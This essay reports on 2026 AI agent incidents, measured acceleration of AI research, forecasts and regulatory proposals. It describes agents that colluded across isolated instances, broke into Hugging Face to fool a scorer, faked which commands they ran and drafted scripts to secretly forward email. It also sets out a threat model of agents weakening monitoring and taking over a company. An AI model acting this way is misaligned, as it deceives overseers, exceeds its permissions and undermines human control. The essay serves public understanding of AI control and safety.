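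They still see the incidents as mainly a security failure. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model to make it less likely to do harm, from control, which limits the model from outside, for example by restricting its network access or monitoring its actions. They argue that known control methods, which OpenAI didn't use, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They don't think existing methods will always be enough, and they want companies to invest much more in control and to be liable for what their agents do. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that liability matters because companies shift responsibility onto others. In her view, they describe a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, and as a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane.

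Narayanan and Kapoor find support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. Agents misbehaved in public, and drew a fierce reaction, while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If dangerous abilities keep arriving this gradually, people will have time to respond to each one. The Indian Express adds that the agents were still working on tasks people had given them and showed little sign of having persistent goals of their own.

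A few cases fit that last point less well. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent that had lost its earlier conversation in a context reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist hidden malicious instructions, but wasn't sure. The unused scripts are weak evidence of a lasting goal, but writing them is also hard to describe as an overzealous attempt to finish a task.

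### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, drew a much more alarming conclusion. She wrote in August that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Her reasons are details of the attack that surprised her. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. In less than a week, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through one message board, which they had set up in a store of software components. Most of the attackers had already found a trick that would produce the answer to any task in the test. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answer, so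 they broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Others helped improve the group's abilities without improving their own results. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but people would have read the same records.

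Cotra feared that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expected the leading agents to be capable of setting one up within six months. She thought the operation could then weaken the monitoring meant to catch it and recruit newer, more capable models as the company handed them more of its work. The agents might end up controlling the company and how it develops AI. If governments and armed forces depended on the same systems by then, the agents could seize power over them too.

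One reader objected that most of the usual routes to a takeover, such as nanotechnology, a biological weapon or a sudden coup by robots, wouldn't be available in six months, but the forecast gives six months only for the first step. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on machines without internet access. That is a good question about the break-in, but it doesn't fully answer Cotra, because the agents' main message board wasn't on the open internet. A third suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for doing so. This probably explains most of what happened, and it agrees with Bostrom's account of instrumental goals, but it explains less well why some agents sacrificed their own results.

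Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Cotra based her phrase "more than 50% of the way" on a comparison of the agents' motives and achievements with earlier cases, and the rest of the way might be far harder. The agents would have to survive a determined search by people who controlled the power supply, and METR has found nothing close to this in its catalogue of incidents. Cotra's argument about concealment is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor take comfort from the agents' clumsy attempts at concealment, but Cotra replies, in effect, that the agents weren't trying to hide from people at all and could easily have done much better if they had been. If she is right, the next case might be less visible even if the agents are no more capable, and people can't count on getting as clear a warning again.

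### A year's progress in six months

How much time people have to respond also depends on how fast AI is improving. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models, and let them interview staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main evidence, an index that combines scores from many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

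METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and that there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

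Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and half waiting for experiments, writing code 12 times as fast makes her work as a whole only 1.8 times as fast.

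The estimate of a doubling could also be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The measurements are also noisy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the test (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

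Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this drawback. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes it unlikely that METR badly misread the data.

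Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when the company either observes AI dramatically accelerating progress or expects it to. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed the speed-up in current models.

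In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found that the staff survey behind the conclusion was too small and too coarse, and that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR later said that Anthropic's August report had understated the speedup. A company that sets its own threshold and decides when it has reached it needs outside reviewers such as METR.

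### Days or years

Bostrom guessed in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. At double the old pace, ten years' worth of progress still takes five years. Developers would have to work at 365 times the old pace to finish it in ten days.

What matters more is whether the pace keeps rising. Suppose it starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year. After t years, the total progress, measured in years at the old rate, is

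2(2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

This reaches ten after about two years and two months. It would take about another five years for the pace to reach 365 times the old one.

If better systems instead do more and more of the research, each doubling of ability might take half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, and the seventh takes less than six days. Progress would then reach Bostrom's timescale of "days", but only after nearly two years of obvious acceleration. People could learn from early versions, which they couldn't do if there were a sudden jump, but they would have less time to learn from each version than from the last.

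Nobody can tell from a single doubling which of these paths, if either, AI is on. Research could slow if the easy discoveries run out, or if experiments need more chips than anyone can make. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion.

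### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known large survey of AI researchers is from late 2023, before any of this happened. AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. It asked some of them how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The median was 5 per cent in a second group, which was asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and in a third, which was asked the second group's question about only the next 100 years.

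These answers can't all be well-considered estimates. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so that can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The groups had different people in them, but with samples of several hundred, the wording probably explains much of the difference. The survey does show that the worry isn't confined to a few activists. It provides almost no evidence about the years before 2030, because none of these questions covered them.

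In the same survey, the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. The answers also depended on the question. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, which ought to be possible at about the same time, the researchers gave a date of 2116.

Specialist forecasters have changed their minds just as sharply. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed back the group's forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years. A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the forecast forward, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

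After METR's report in November, all the group's forecasters expected an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Eli Lifland's median estimate had previously been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a form of oversight, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

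Mowshowitz shares much of this alarm but thinks some people are overreacting. He asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and considers a permanent loss of human control that year realistic but unlikely.

Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance that benchmarks would accelerate as they did. But if one report can move a careful forecaster's median by three years, the median was never precise, and the new one probably isn't either. Forecasters have also often expected progress too soon. In 1964 Arthur Samuel expected businessmen to be talking to computers about their problems within about twenty years, and it took nearly sixty. The forecasts of 2026 rest on much better measurements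 than his did, but they still depend on extrapolating from measured progress on well-defined tasks to control over the world.

Given this uncertainty, Mowshowitz argues that plans should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. People can test Cotra's forecast soon, because the six months it covers end in February 2027. Researchers could also test in a controlled setting whether agents can set up a hidden operation, without waiting for them to try it in earnest.

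### Pauses, promises and bills

In July 2026, 1,378 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the automation of AI research. The signatories warned of a "real risk" that AI abilities will grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them (the text is in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, consider the matter uncertain but think the government should take steps now that would do little harm if the risk proved exaggerated.

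On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work with its Astra model that didn't meet its new security requirements. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research to make models more capable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. He still thought stopping AI development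 altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An effect this small is plausible because the delay affects one training run at one company, and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. Better security could still matter more than the days gained, especially if it stops someone from stealing a model.

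According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside Anthropic can check that the delay is real, because the company's documents are the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic's October share prospectus had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so part of November's news was old. The blogger accepts that there was probably some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same prospectus contains a deeper conflict. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

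That pressure is the main argument for rules that bind every company. So far the US government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September several AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not what Bostrom meant by the term. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could read the records that nobody reads now, if the companies give them access.

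Members of Congress have put forward stronger measures, none of which is law. The newsletter Transformer compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced in July, it would also have permanently overridden state laws, as Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* notes, but the revised version leaves stronger ones in place.
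- **The MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow.

Approval before release would do little about the kind of 2026 incident in which agents were still in testing or internal use. Evaluators inside the companies would be better placed to notice such incidents, and liability would, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, give the companies a reason to prevent them. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it tomorrow, they would start in mid-2028, after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over AI research.

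A law in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. In The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Nate Soares, who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, took some encouragement from a speech in which the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, warned of "loss of control" over AI. According to the article, the United States and the Soviet Union regulated nuclear weapons while they were rivals. Thickstun thinks such a catastrophe is far off, but he also considers some international cooperation necessary. He is fairly hopeful about it because few companies and countries can afford to build the most advanced models, so the people who would have to agree could fit in one room.
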